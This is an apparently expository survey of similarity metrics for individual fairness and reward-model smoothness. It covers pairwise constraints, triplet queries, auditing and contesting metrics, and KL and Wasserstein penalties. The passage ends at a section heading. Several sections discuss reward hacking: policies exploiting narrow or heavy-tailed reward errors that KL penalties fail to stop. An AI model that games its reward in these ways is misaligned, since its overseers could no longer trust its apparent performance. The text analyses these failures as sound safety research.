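Without any constraints, the best rule was wrong about 32 percent of defendants. Some students' constraints hardly changed this error rate, while others were so restrictive that the best option was to mix that rule with random guesses. The number of constraints explained only part of the difference. Among students who had imposed about 16 constraints, error rates varied by nearly 8 percentage points when the rule's treatment of constrained pairs could differ by up to 0.3. Some of this variation may come from the pairs each student happened to see. When Jung and colleagues pooled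 all 1,432 constraints, they could recover the original accuracy by giving up roughly a quarter of them.

Their framework also lets people say that one person should be treated at least as well as another. This kind of answer distinguishes a reward from its reversal, which no similarity judgement can do, but it is very close to an ordinary preference comparison.

Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, likewise replace the metric with a graph that links people who deserve equal treatment. When two groups are hard to compare, such as researchers in fields with different citation habits, they rank each group separately and link people at the same level, for example the top tenth of each. Judges then don't have to compare people across the two groups, because the method assumes that the top tenths of both fields are equally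 deserving.

### How similar, and how much difference to allow

A list of similar pairs doesn't specify how much their scores may differ. *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) reports separate surveys on similarity and on allowable score differences. In the first, ten annotators judged the similarity of 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants, without seeing anyone's race. Their agreement was 0.55 for the Black pairs and 0.51 for the white pairs, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

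Respondents in the second survey saw pairs of similar defendants with different risk scores and judged whether the gap was acceptable. Thirty Black and thirty white respondents judged 200 pairs each. The typical Black respondent was equally likely to accept or reject a gap of 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the typical white respondent, that gap was 0.063. The samples were too small to establish that the two populations differ. Respondents agreed with one another less about acceptable gaps than the annotators had about similarity, with agreement scores of 0.40 and 0.43.

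The first survey measures the distance d in the Lipschitz constraint, and the second measures the constant L. Both are needed because triplet queries and judgements that two cases are similar do not set the scale of d. Doubling every distance would leave the answer to every triplet query unchanged.

Meeting several people's standards at once can require larger changes to scores than meeting any one person's. In an example adapted from Shah, four defendants have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One panel wants the first two scores to be at most 1/6 apart, and the last two as well. Another panel wants the middle two to be at most 1/6 apart. A developer can satisfy either panel alone without moving any score by more than 1/12. Satisfying both panels means the first and last scores can be at most 1/2 apart, so at least one of them has to move by at least 1/4.

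Scores can also meet the limits simply by being squeezed closer together. When Shah moved every score to a tenth of its original distance from 0.5, all observed violations disappeared and accuracy stayed at 68 percent. Dividing every reward by ten would similarly make the reward function ten times smoother without changing which answer scores highest. In reward learning, fitting the rewards to people's preferences prevents this, because under the usual formula two answers' rewards must differ by about 1.1 to predict that 75 percent of judgements will favour one of them.

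Whoever designs the survey also influences the metric. Shah treats the panel, the choice of pairs and the features that describe each defendant as parts of the standard, because the same formula means something different when applied to other features. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation of U.S. Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) describes an experiment in which four groups of participants judged the same 14 pairs of defendants. One group saw only criminal histories, while the others also saw demographic details. The researchers paid bonuses for judgements that matched common sense, which encourages care but may also make people's views look more uniform than they are.

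### Which two movements are most alike

The most direct test in reward learning comes from *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which considers a home robot that serves coffee. On some days its owner wants the mug far from the laptop, in case of a spill, and on others close to it, to keep the rest of the table clear. The preferred movement changes, but distance from the laptop matters in both cases. If the robot has already learned which features matter, it should need fewer preference judgements to learn what someone wants on a given day.

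To find these features, the researchers show people three movements and ask which two are most similar. A neural network φ turns each movement into a short vector, and the distance between two movements is the squared length of the difference between their vectors:

d(a, b) = ‖φ(a) − φ(b)‖².

Suppose a person picks a and b as the similar pair, leaving c as the odd one out. The training loss for this answer is

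max(d(a, b) − d(a, c) + α, 0) + max(d(b, a) − d(b, c) + α, 0).

The loss is zero only if c is further from a than b is, and further from b than a is, by at least α in each case. For example, let α = 1, d(a, b) = 0.5, d(a, c) = 1.2 and d(b, c) = 2. The second term is zero, but the first is 0.3, so training pulls a and b together and pushes a and c apart. The squared lengths can violate the triangle inequality, but their square roots form a proper metric.

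A second network then learns a reward from ordinary preference comparisons, using only the vectors from φ, so it gives the same reward to movements that share a vector. Bobu and colleagues don't otherwise limit how steeply the reward can change. Their experiments therefore test whether the similarity answers identify the right features, but not whether a smoothness safeguard built on those features would prevent reward hacking.

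In simulation, they compared this method with several others on a small grid and on a robot arm. Each arm movement was described by 2,037 numbers, but only four features mattered: the arm's distances from the table, the laptop and a person, and whether it held the cup upright. Simulated users answered between 100 and 1,000 similarity queries by comparing these features. To make the comparison fair, they gave some of the other methods the same number of preference judgements instead.

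With 1,000 queries, the similarity method recovered the features more accurately than every alternative in both environments, and the rewards built on it predicted new preferences better. With only 100 queries, it was no better than a random, untrained network on the robot arm. Pretraining on preferences often did worse than the random network, apparently because it picked up features that happened to correlate with the preferences in the training data.

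The simulated users answered easily because they compared all the features by a fixed formula. To test real people, Bobu and colleagues recruited ten users aged 20 to 28, most with a technical background. This time only two features were relevant, the robot arm's distances from the table and the laptop. Each user answered 100 similarity queries. The researchers then assigned each user a scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen that made it safer for the arm to stay high above the table, and collected 100 preference comparisons.

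Using all 1,000 similarity answers halved the error in recovering the two features, compared with a random network. Accuracy at predicting preferences also showed a statistically significant rise, but a much smaller one than in simulation. The method worked almost as well when the researchers left out the user's own similarity answers. This is the strongest evidence that one group's similarity judgements can help in learning another person's preferences.

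However, the study doesn't show that similarity queries are a better use of people's time than preference queries. The random network received no similarity answers, so the other network had the benefit of 1,000 extra human judgements. Only the simulations compared equal numbers of similarity and preference judgements.

### What people with opposite preferences can share

Some of the ten users found it hard to trade off the two features. To see why, suppose movement B is 30 centimetres higher above the table than movement A, and movement C is 20 centimetres further from the laptop than A. Someone who counts every centimetre equally will say A is more like C, but someone who thinks distance from the laptop matters twice as much will count the 20 centimetres as 40 and say A is more like B.

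Neither answer depends on whether the person wants the mug near the laptop or far from it, so similarity answers reveal how much each feature matters relative to the others, but not which direction is better. Two people with opposite preferences can share a metric without compromise, though this isn't always possible if their priorities differ. Sharing a metric is better than learning a separate reward for each person, but the similarity answers still aren't neutral. Deciding how many centimetres above the table are worth one centimetre from the laptop is an often difficult value judgement.

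A smoothness safeguard can allow for some disagreement about priorities because its weights are only upper limits. Suppose one person's rewards change by at most 2 per metre of height and 1 per metre from the laptop, and another's by at most 1 and 3. A metric with weights of 2 and 3 permits both people's rewards, although it catches fewer errors than a metric made for either person alone. Averaging gives weights of 1.5 and 2, which would prevent the second person's reward from reflecting how much the laptop matters. Triplet queries reveal only the ratios of 2 to 1 and 1 to 3, so choosing the larger weights requires a further question, such as Shah's about acceptable gaps, to put both people's priorities on a common scale.

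Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that answers to similarity queries may depend partly on preferences. Their study couldn't settle this, because the researchers assigned users their preferences only after the users had answered the queries. The researchers had also told users beforehand which two features mattered and why, and they concede that this almost "engineered" the users' internal representation. With more than two features and no such briefing, people would have to decide for themselves what to pay attention to, and their answers might agree less.

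### Similarity between right and wrong actions

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether judging similarity as people do helps a program learn moral judgements. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and asked people to rate how moral each one was, from 0 to 100. They also asked people how similar the actions were.

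A simple learning program then made 1,000 choices, each from a set of ten actions drawn from 25 of the 50. After each choice, it received a slightly noisy version of the action's morality rating as a reward. It predicted the ratings of untried actions from a fixed table of similarities, so a low rating for stealing sweets would also lower its estimate for similar thefts. Afterwards, it chose among the other 25 actions without feedback.

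The researchers repeated this with similarity tables from 16 embedding models and four GPT models. The more closely a table matched human similarity judgements, the higher the average rating of the actions the program chose, and the fewer actions rated below 50 it chose. This held both while the program was learning and on the new actions. Similarities between old and new actions mattered more than similarities among the old ones.

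The pattern held for most of the ten values that Wynn and colleagues tested, including honesty and fairness, with 20 people rating each action. The exception was an action's difficulty, where a closer match didn't significantly improve choices among new actions. The researchers suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual. When they replaced the ratings with the number of characters in each description, people's similarity judgments were no longer the best guide, as one would expect.

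These results support using one metric for several values. But people may consider two actions similar partly because both are wrong. If so, the similarity table already contains some of the values that the program is supposed to learn. The researchers' simulation doesn't rule this out, because its undamaged similarity table came from the morality scores themselves. Damaging that table made the program choose worse actions, and using a bad enough table was worse than ignoring similarity.

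All the raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States, and averaging their ratings removed their disagreements before learning began. The experiment therefore can't show whether people with different moral views would agree on which actions are alike.

### Answers that fit no metric

Even one person's similarity judgements may not fit a metric. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky challenged the assumption that they do. A metric has to give the same distance in both directions, but people judge Nepal to be more similar to China than China is to Nepal. According to the psychologist Dedre Gentner, Tversky's explanation is that a country's distinctive features count for less when it is the standard of comparison. Most people know more about China, so the two countries seem more similar when China is the standard.

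Comparisons can also be circular. Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997), in *Similarity in context*, found that people reliably judged a target to be more similar to A than to B, more similar to B than to C, and more similar to C than to A. No set of distances can reproduce these answers. Ilvento's sorting procedure might not even detect the contradiction, because once people have said that A is closer than B and B is closer than C, a sorting algorithm can infer the order of A and C without asking. Preferences can form cycles too, and the Bradley–Terry model can't represent those either, so circularity is no reason to favour preference judgements.

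Tversky also reported that people's answers depend on the other options. In one experiment, people chose which of three faces looked most like a neutral one. The three always included a frowning face and a smiling face. When the third was also smiling, more people chose the frowning face. Tversky concluded that the extra smile made smiling a more important feature, so the neutral and frowning faces seemed more alike.

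Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated the experiment with larger samples, along with a similar one about countries. They found the same pattern, with an average effect of 4.75 percent, but it has a simpler explanation. People who think a neutral face looks most like a smiling one have two smiling faces to choose from, so their choices are split between the two. The frowning face then gets a larger share even if nobody's sense of similarity has changed. When participants ranked all three faces, which removes the effect of splitting, there was no sign of Tversky's effect. FORRT's *Features of similarity*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports a remaining effect of 0.41 percent, which is not statistically significant.

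This famous experiment is weaker evidence that context changes similarity than its reputation suggests, but the circular comparisons still need an explanation. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) argue that comparing two things helps determine which of their features people consider. If they are right, a person may not have a complete metric for the questions to uncover. The same person may focus on the dose when comparing 5 mg and 50 mg of a medicine, but judge mostly by tone when comparing two long explanations of how to take it.

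Developers can make the answers more consistent by naming the purpose, for example by asking which two explanations are equally safe for a patient to follow. This also makes the metric more likely to reflect the dose. But whoever writes that question has decided that safety matters more than tone, and an annotator who cares about being spoken to kindly has no way to say so.

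## Publishing, auditing and contesting a metric

People can object to a metric only if they can see it, or at least its effects, and if someone has the power to change it. Fairness researchers have proposed publishing the metric in advance, calculating it from a finished model, or letting people complain about particular pairs without stating a metric. Courts face a similar problem in discrimination cases, where they must decide whether two employees are alike enough to compare.

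### A public metric and a private objective

Many organisations already compare people by a metric without calling it one, such as a credit score or the formula a college uses to combine grades with test scores. Dwork and colleagues give these examples and want organisations to publish these metrics. Under their proposal, a regulator or civil rights organisation would supply the metric, which would stay open to revision, and the company classifying people would keep its own commercial aims.

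"Fairness Through Awareness" proposes that a trusted party apply the metric, so that no one has to trust the company to do it. In the paper's credit card example, Capital One chooses offers with the help of an advertising network that tracks people's browsing and shopping and sorts them into 66 groups. Under the proposal, Capital One would submit its aims as a loss function, and the network, as the trusted party, would assign people to groups with probabilities that respect the metric. As long as Capital One sees only the groups, nothing it does with them can make two people's chances of getting an offer differ by more than the metric allows. A regulator therefore only has to check the network.

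A smooth reward doesn't give the same protection, because the constraint limits the gap between two answers' scores, not how often the policy produces each answer. A policy trained to maximise the reward can choose the higher-scoring answer every time, even if the scores differ by only 0.01.

The developer of a chatbot usually does all the jobs that Dwork and colleagues want to separate. An outside body could still set the metric, because their framework can be used to certify an existing model as well as to build a new one. The body would submit pairs of answers to the reward model and compare the differences in their rewards with the published limits. It would need access to the scores but not to the preference data or the model's weights.

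Dwork and colleagues only partly answer how anyone would obtain the metric. They think machine learning could help set distances within a group, but that comparisons between groups may need human insight. They suggest asking a panel of experts for distances but leave open how many questions the panel would have to answer. They would also like people to choose from a menu of metrics, each protecting different attributes, but don't know whether it makes sense to apply different metrics to different people. More than a decade later, *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) still describes the missing metric as the bottleneck that has prevented widespread adoption.

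Keeping a metric open to revision also has a drawback, since revisions can force scores to change, and Shah calculates by how much. Suppose the old standard lets two defendants' scores differ by 0.4 and a new one allows only 0.1. Scores of 0 and 0.4 must then each move by 0.15. Loosening the standard from 0.1 to 0.4 would require no change. If the developer has to keep meeting the old standard as well, the largest change to any score among 100 defendants may have to be up to 50 times as large as the new standard alone would require.

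Shah points out that if each community sets its own standard, a model could give everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in another a score of 1 without violating either standard. Someone therefore needs the authority to compare people across communities, and Shah calls combining the standards "a further normative choice".

### Calculating the metric from a finished model

Judging whether a metric is reasonable may be easier than constructing one. Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, therefore start with a model and look for a metric under which it is fair, so that people can discuss whether that metric suits the task.

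A model that is fair under one metric is also fair under any larger one, so we learn little about a model from its fairness under a very large metric. Yeom and Fredrikson therefore look for a minimal metric. A metric in a chosen family is minimal if the model satisfies the Lipschitz constraint with L = 1 under it, but not under any other metric in the family whose distances are all equal or smaller. If the family contains every possible metric, the minimal one is the model's implied metric, which is the gap between its outputs. This metric is exact but as complicated as the model, so Yeom and Fredrikson restrict the family to formulas that give each feature a weight.

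For a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient β and adds the results, the minimal metric in this family is

d(x, y) = |β₁| · |x₁ − y₁| + … + |βₖ| · |xₖ − yₖ|.

The gap between two outputs can't exceed this sum, and it equals the sum when all the feature differences push the output in the same direction. So no smaller metric of this kind would work.

Suppose a linear reward model scores answers to medical questions as follows:

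r = 1.5 · (1 if the dose is right, 0 if not) + 0.8 · (length in hundreds of words) − 0.5 · (number of hedging words).

We can read its minimal metric straight from the coefficients.

| Difference between two answers | Distance |
|---|---|
| Only one gives the right dose | 1.5 |
| One is 100 words longer | 0.8 |
| One has an extra hedging word | 0.5 |

A patients' group could use this table without knowing anything about neural networks. It might object that 200 extra words count for 1.6, more than a wrong dose does, and ask the developer to reduce the weight on length.

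However, the table doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the reward, so it would look the same for a model that preferred wrong doses. It also hides trade-offs between features. If the answer with the wrong dose is 188 words longer, the extra length offsets the error, and the two answers get almost exactly the same reward. The implied metric puts them nearly 0 apart, but the minimal metric puts them 3 apart, as if the model distinguished them sharply. People who examine the weights should therefore also see examples of answers that get nearly the same reward.

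The choice of units can also mislead, because the weight on length falls from 0.8 to 0.008 if the developer counts single words. A weight of zero shows only that the model doesn't use a feature directly. A reward model could ignore dialect but penalise unusual spelling, which would affect people who write in dialect in much the same way.

Most reward models are neural networks, whose minimal weighted metrics are hard to compute. Yeom and Fredrikson instead make a network satisfy a metric that people can read. They take the metric's relative weights from a simple linear model trained on the same data. They then add random noise to each input many times and record how often the network gives each answer. Features with small weights get more noise, so they can have little influence on the result. With 100,000 noisy copies of each input, there is a less than 0.02 percent chance that the difference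 between two people's results exceeds the metric's limit by more than 0.01.

They tested this on data about incomes, reoffending, the risk of involvement in a shooting, and epileptic seizures. With normally distributed noise, the networks roughly matched or beat the linear models. The seizure data are the most informative test, because the original network was right 96.6 percent of the time and the linear model only 82.2 percent. The noise lowered the network's accuracy there by at most 0.2 percentage points under two of the three types of metric. On the other data sets, the original network was within 1.5 points of the linear model, so it had little advantage to lose.

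These results show that a readable metric can be enforced with little loss of accuracy. But the experiments did not test whether people could use the weights to judge a model, which was the original purpose. The seizure model has 178 weights, one for each reading of electrical activity in the brain, and few members of the public could say which are too large.

### Objecting to pairs

People can also object to how a model treats a pair without seeing any weights. In *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2020), a small group of people arrives in each round and a model scores them. An auditor looks at the scores and may name one pair who should have been treated more similarly, without having to state a distance.

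The auditor's sense of similarity may violate the triangle inequality and change from round to round. The only requirement is that it be the same in both directions, but that still rules out lopsided judgements like the one about Nepal and China.

*Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (Bechavod and Roth, 2022) describes how to turn an auditor's objection that two similar people received very different scores into training data. The method adds several copies of both people to the data, labelling the one with the higher score as a reject and the other as an accept. A model that keeps their scores far apart makes more errors on these copies, so training pulls the scores together. With a reward model, a developer could add a penalty that grows with the gap between the rewards for two answers that an auditor has flagged.

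Bechavod, Jung and Wu prove that the number of rounds with a violation grows roughly as the square root of the total number of rounds. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, that means about 100 violations in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million. The model also becomes nearly as accurate as the best one that would have avoided violations in every round.

This guarantee suits reward models better than one that holds only on average over a fixed population, because it applies even if an adversary chooses which cases arrive. A policy that searches for errors in its reward is much like such an adversary. But the guarantee counts a trivial violation and a disastrous one equally. It also requires an auditor who detects a violation whenever there is one, which is difficult because a batch of 20 answers contains 190 pairs and training a chatbot can involve a great many batches.

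### When auditors disagree

A single auditor may be biased, so Bechavod and Roth use a panel instead. A pair counts as a violation if at least a fraction γ of the panel objects. If γ is small enough, one member's objection is sufficient, while γ = 1 requires the whole panel to object.

For example, suppose five auditors would allow two people's scores to differ by at most 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the scores differ by 0.3. Three of the five auditors object. If γ = 0.6, this is a violation, because the limit for the pair is the third-smallest distance, 0.2. If γ = 0.8, the limit is the fourth-smallest, 0.4, and the panel accepts the gap. The panel's verdict on each pair matches that of one member, who holds what Bechavod and Roth call the "swing vote", but that member may differ from pair to pair.

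The auditors don't need to answer new questions when γ changes. Bechavod and Roth count this as an advantage because a developer can use the same answers to compare the accuracy of stricter and looser rules. But whoever sets γ can also use those answers to see which objections would be upheld at each value before choosing one.

Majority voting can produce a set of limits that no single auditor chose. Suppose answer A is short and formal, B is short and warm, and C is long and warm. One auditor thinks only length matters, another thinks only tone matters, and a third thinks neither does. The table shows how far each auditor would let the rewards for each pair of answers differ.

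| Auditor's view | A and B | B and C | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only length matters | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only tone matters | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither matters | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority rule | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The majority requires A and B to have the same reward, and likewise B and C. A and C must then have the same reward, although two of the three auditors would let them differ. The majority's distances violate the triangle inequality even though each auditor's distances satisfy it.

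A panel could use other rules, such as upholding an objection if most members share it or if a patients' representative makes it. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) allows any rule under which extra objections can never cancel a violation. This excludes, for example, a rule that recognises a violation only when exactly one auditor objects. The number and identities of the auditors can also change from round to round.

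Counting objections limits what a dishonest auditor can do. In the example with five auditors and γ = 0.6, replacing one honest member could move the limit from 0.2 to as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.4. But if objections must be unanimous, a developer needs only one friendly auditor to block them all.

Pooling auditors' measurements is more fragile. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), 20 honest auditors used their own data to estimate how differently a language model treated two groups. The middle 90 percent of their estimates spanned 0.14 when their data were similar but 1.81, out of a possible 2, when their data were very different. Many auditors got the direction of the difference wrong. Combining the data solved this problem, but one auditor colluding with the platform could then move the combined estimate to any value by submitting invented figures. The test concerned group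 averages, not pairs, but auditors of reward models could have the same problems if each saw only one kind of conversation.

### Who is "similarly situated"

American courts have long judged similarity pair by pair. An employee who alleges discrimination often has to name a comparator, a colleague of another race or sex who was in a similar situation but got better treatment. In 2019 a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, reconsidered how similar the two must be. *11th Circuit Clarifies "Similarly Situated" Standard for Discrimination Claims* (Burr & Forman, 2019) describes the case, in which a Black detective in Union City, Georgia, had lost her job and named two white men as comparators.

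The Eleventh Circuit's earlier decisions had used conflicting standards, and the judges called the result "a mess", according to the legal news site JD Supra. They rejected both "nearly identical" and "same or similar" and required comparators to be "similarly situated in all material respects", according to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Lewis v. City of Union City, No. 15-11362 (11th Cir. 2019)* (2019). Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Eleventh Circuit Clarifies "Similarly Situated" Standard for Discrimination* states that a valid comparator will typically have engaged in the same basic misconduct under the same employment policy, but that courts must decide what is material case by case.

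The detective lost because, as the legal database Midpage records, her comparators were subject to different policies and had different underlying conditions, and the timing also differed. The vote was nine to three. According to a partial dissent, the majority had made the burden of proof too demanding.

In terms of a metric, "nearly identical" sets a small radius around the employee and "same or similar" a larger one, while "material" leaves each court to decide which differences count towards the distance. Westen thought the maxim of treating like cases alike could never supply that judgement. The courts have a procedural advantage, because judges give their reasons in public, dissenters can publish theirs, and the losing side can often appeal. But the employee has to prove the similarity, whereas an auditor in the scheme of Bechavod and colleagues only has to point to a pair.

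The legal scholar Goldberg (2011), in *Discrimination by Comparison*, argues that courts rely too much on comparators, because employees often can't find one, particularly in a mobile, knowledge-based economy. A pregnant employee or someone with a unique job may have no comparable colleague. Sullivan (2009), in *The Phoenix from the Ash*, by contrast, sees comparators as a simpler and more direct way to prove discrimination than the formal structures that preoccupy courts and scholars. The two positions are compatible, since a comparator can be strong evidence when one exists, but the lack of one doesn't show that the employer acted fairly.

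Reward models have a similar problem with answers that are far from every labelled one. But an auditor, or anyone else with access to the model, can make a comparator by rewriting a question in standard English, then check whether the score of the answer changes. An employee can't make one, because they can't repeat a career as a person of another race.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies this idea to software that scores job applicants. The method neutralises the details in an application that might reveal a protected characteristic and measures how much the score changes. According to the paper, this requires only query access and no similarity metric. The auditor doesn't need a complete metric but still has to decide which details to neutralise, which amounts to setting the distance between the original and altered applications to zero. A rejected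 applicant could dispute the choice of details more easily than a full table of distances, because it concerns one application and a short list of changes.

### What outsiders can learn about reward models

Rejected loan applicants know that the lender has turned them down, but a chatbot user sees only one answer, without its score or the alternatives that training discouraged. A reward can also affect people who never use the chatbot, such as a patient whose relative asks it about a dose. Few of these people could identify a pair of answers to contest, so they depend on auditors with access to the reward model.

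Auditors have access to some reward models. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compares how eight leading ones score text about different demographic groups and finds statistically significant differences in all eight. Even Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, one of the two models with the smallest gaps, scored the two groups differently in 24 of 28 pairs. Most of the models had similar patterns of bias, which may come from similar training data and methods. If so, using one of these models to check another would miss the errors they share.

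Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, tested open-source reward models with ten kinds of change, such as typing errors in the prompt or a different format for the answer. They measured how much each change lowered a model's confidence in the answer that people preferred. A model fails if the fall is statistically significant and its size exceeds a tolerance that the auditor sets. They say there is no universal default for this tolerance. The auditor therefore chooses which changes shouldn't matter and how large an effect to tolerate, much as a regulator would choose d and L.

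Their measure of size divides the average fall in confidence by the standard deviation of the fall across examples. Suppose one model's confidence falls by 0.05 on average with a standard deviation of 0.2, and another's falls by 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The sizes are 0.25 and 1, so with a tolerance of 0.5 only the second model fails, although its confidence fell less. Anyone who disputes an audit would need to know such details as well as the list of changes.

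Some developers also publish documentation. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) includes a model card for a reward model that scores the fairness of a language model's reasoning. The card lists the developer, the licence, the training method and the relevant groups, and it rules out use in high-stakes decisions. Readers can learn from it whom to contact and what the model is for, but they would still have to query the model to find out which pieces of reasoning it treats as similar.

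Published training data let outsiders contest the human judgements. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of HH-RLHF, a public collection of preferences between chatbot answers. The audit paired examples with close neighbours to find contradictory labels, and a further check confirmed 3,869 contradictions. In these cases, a language model trained on the data favoured, on average, the answer that the label had rejected, with a mean reward margin of −0.22, compared with +0.72 on clean examples. This is evidence that many of the flagged labels were inconsistent with the rest. But the audit needed its own similarity metric to find the neighbours, and a minority opinion can look like a contradiction.

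All these audits rely on access that a developer can refuse. If the developer keeps its reward model and preference data private, outsiders can test only the finished chatbot. They can see whether it answers two similar questions differently, but not whether the reward model, the metric or some other part of training caused the difference.

### Contesting distances in an embedding

A learned metric can be hard to discuss even with access to the weights. The last layer of a typical reward model is linear, so the formula from Yeom and Fredrikson gives an exact minimal metric on the internal vectors. But the coordinates of those vectors usually have no agreed meaning, and the metric depends on which axes the developer uses to describe the vectors.

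Suppose the reward is the sum of two internal coordinates, so each has a weight of 1. If one answer is 1 higher than another on the first coordinate and 1 lower on the second, the two answers get the same reward but are at distance 2. If the same vectors are described using axes turned by 45 degrees, one new coordinate has a weight of about 1.41, the other has a weight of 0, and the two answers are at distance 0. A developer could therefore change the published metric without changing the reward model, and choose whichever version looked better.

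People can avoid this problem by objecting to pairs of texts, which they can compare without understanding any coordinates. Frias's audit found an embedding that put "Withhold the study drug" very close to "Administer the study drug", and a doctor could object to that at once. But if the distance came from a pretrained model such as Llama or Gemma, the developer might not be able to defend it. A court has to explain why a difference is material, whereas the people who trained the embedding may never have considered this pair.

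It is also hard to correct one distance without changing others. A developer could add a special rule for the two instructions, but the same error would remain in similar sentences. Retraining the embedding might correct those too, but it would change the distances between pairs that nobody had complained about and could undo earlier corrections. To detect this, the developer would have to keep every pair from a successful objection and retest them all after each change to the model.

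## Safeguards that need no metric on states

A developer who can't defend an embedding's distances might prefer a safeguard that doesn't measure how similar two answers are. Several such safeguards limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, or prepare it for many possible rewards instead of one. But someone still has to choose the starting point or the list of possible rewards.

### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

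The standard safeguard for chatbots is the KL penalty. Training maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy, β sets the strength of the penalty, and π_ref is a reference policy, usually the same language model before reward training. The divergence is a sum over all possible answers y:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

Each term in the KL divergence contains only the two probabilities of a single answer. Relabeling the answers reorders the terms but doesn't change the sum, so the divergence can't depend on the content of the answers. *Cramer-Rao Lower Bound and Information Geometry* (2013) cites a proof that only one family of divergences, which includes KL, has this invariance.

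The Wasserstein distance, by contrast, requires a cost function for moving probability from one answer to another. Khan and Zhang (2022) point out in *When Optimal Transport Meets Information Geometry* that this function depends on the context and is part of the problem statement.

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain polite reply 50 percent of the time, a near-identical reply 1 percent of the time, and an insult 1 percent of the time. A metric puts the near-identical reply at distance 0.05 from the polite one and the insult at distance 1. Training then moves 10 percentage points of probability from the polite reply to one of the other two. In the last row of the table, the reference policy gives the insult only once in 10,000 replies.

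| Where the 10 percent goes | Probability under the reference policy | KL divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical reply | 1% | 0.17 | 0.005 |
| Insult | 1% | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| Insult | 0.01% | 0.60 | 0.1 |

The KL penalty is the same for the harmless change and the harmful one if the reference policy makes both replies equally likely. It discourages insults more strongly only if the reference policy rarely insults people. The penalty therefore depends on the reference policy instead of a metric, and the reference policy also encodes values. Christian and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma favour different words before any preference training, and a KL penalty keeps the trained policy close to whichever model the developer started from.

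### What a metric would add

*Information Geometry for the Working Information Theorist* (2023) begins its examples of transport distances with the discrete metric. Under that metric, the Wasserstein distance is the share of probability that has moved, which is 10 percent in every row of the table. By Pinsker's inequality, this share is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so a KL penalty limits it too. The discrete metric is useless for a smoothness constraint, but it works here because the reference policy specifies which behavior to stay close to.

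A more informative metric gives a tighter guarantee if the reward model's errors are smooth. Suppose the error changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, and no two answers are more than 1 apart. If we know only that 10 percent of the probability has moved, the average error may have risen by up to 0.2. If we also know that this probability moved only 0.05, the average error can have risen by at most 0.01.

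*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) introduces a penalty of this kind. It replaces the KL penalty with an approximate Wasserstein distance between the trained and reference policies' next-token probabilities. In the paper's example, the reference policy describes a picture of a small cat as "cat". Standard divergences don't show that a policy preferring "kitten" is closer to the reference than one preferring "table". In tests on a model with 2 billion weights, GPT-4 preferred the new policy's summaries to those of a KL-trained policy 61 percent of the time, but only 53 percent of the time with 7 billion weights.

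Na and colleagues call the cost of swapping two tokens "user-defined", but they took it from distances between the reference model's own token embeddings. Switching from straight-line to cosine distance slightly improved the results, and they interpret this as robustness to the choice of cost. But both versions used the same embeddings, so the test doesn't show what happens if those embeddings place dissimilar tokens close together.

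### Rare answers with huge rewards

With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If β = 0.1, an answer a trillion times rarer than another under the reference policy becomes equally common once its reward is about 2.8 higher. The penalty makes a narrow peak in the reward harder to exploit but doesn't flatten it. It also discourages a rare, excellent answer as much as an equally rare exploit.

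Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely if rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. For any average reward, however high, some policy can then achieve it with a divergence as small as we like.

For example, suppose the chance that a reference answer scores above t is 1/t³. A new policy could raise the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand. This adds at least 1 to the average reward, with a divergence of about 0.013 from the reference. Raising the chance of a score above a million to one in a million adds just as much, with a divergence of only about 0.00003. Almost all the policy's answers are the same as before, so if the huge scores are errors, true quality hardly improves. If the chance of a score above t were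 e^−t instead, the divergence would be about 1 in both cases.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty can raise true quality as far as we like.

Their tests on two open reward models mostly suggested light tails. The best string an automated search found scored about 1.9 above the average answer but was extremely improbable under the chatbot they used as a reference. A policy that used this string 1 percent of the time would have a divergence of about 13 from that chatbot and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings. The researchers also think errors in practice do depend on quality, which may be why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true scores fall.

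A Lipschitz constraint rules out heavy-tailed rewards if the distance between any two answers is bounded, because the range of rewards is then bounded too. Capping the reward also rules out heavy tails, and it needs no metric. But Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can create errors. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the cap, however large.

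### Penalising the states a policy visits

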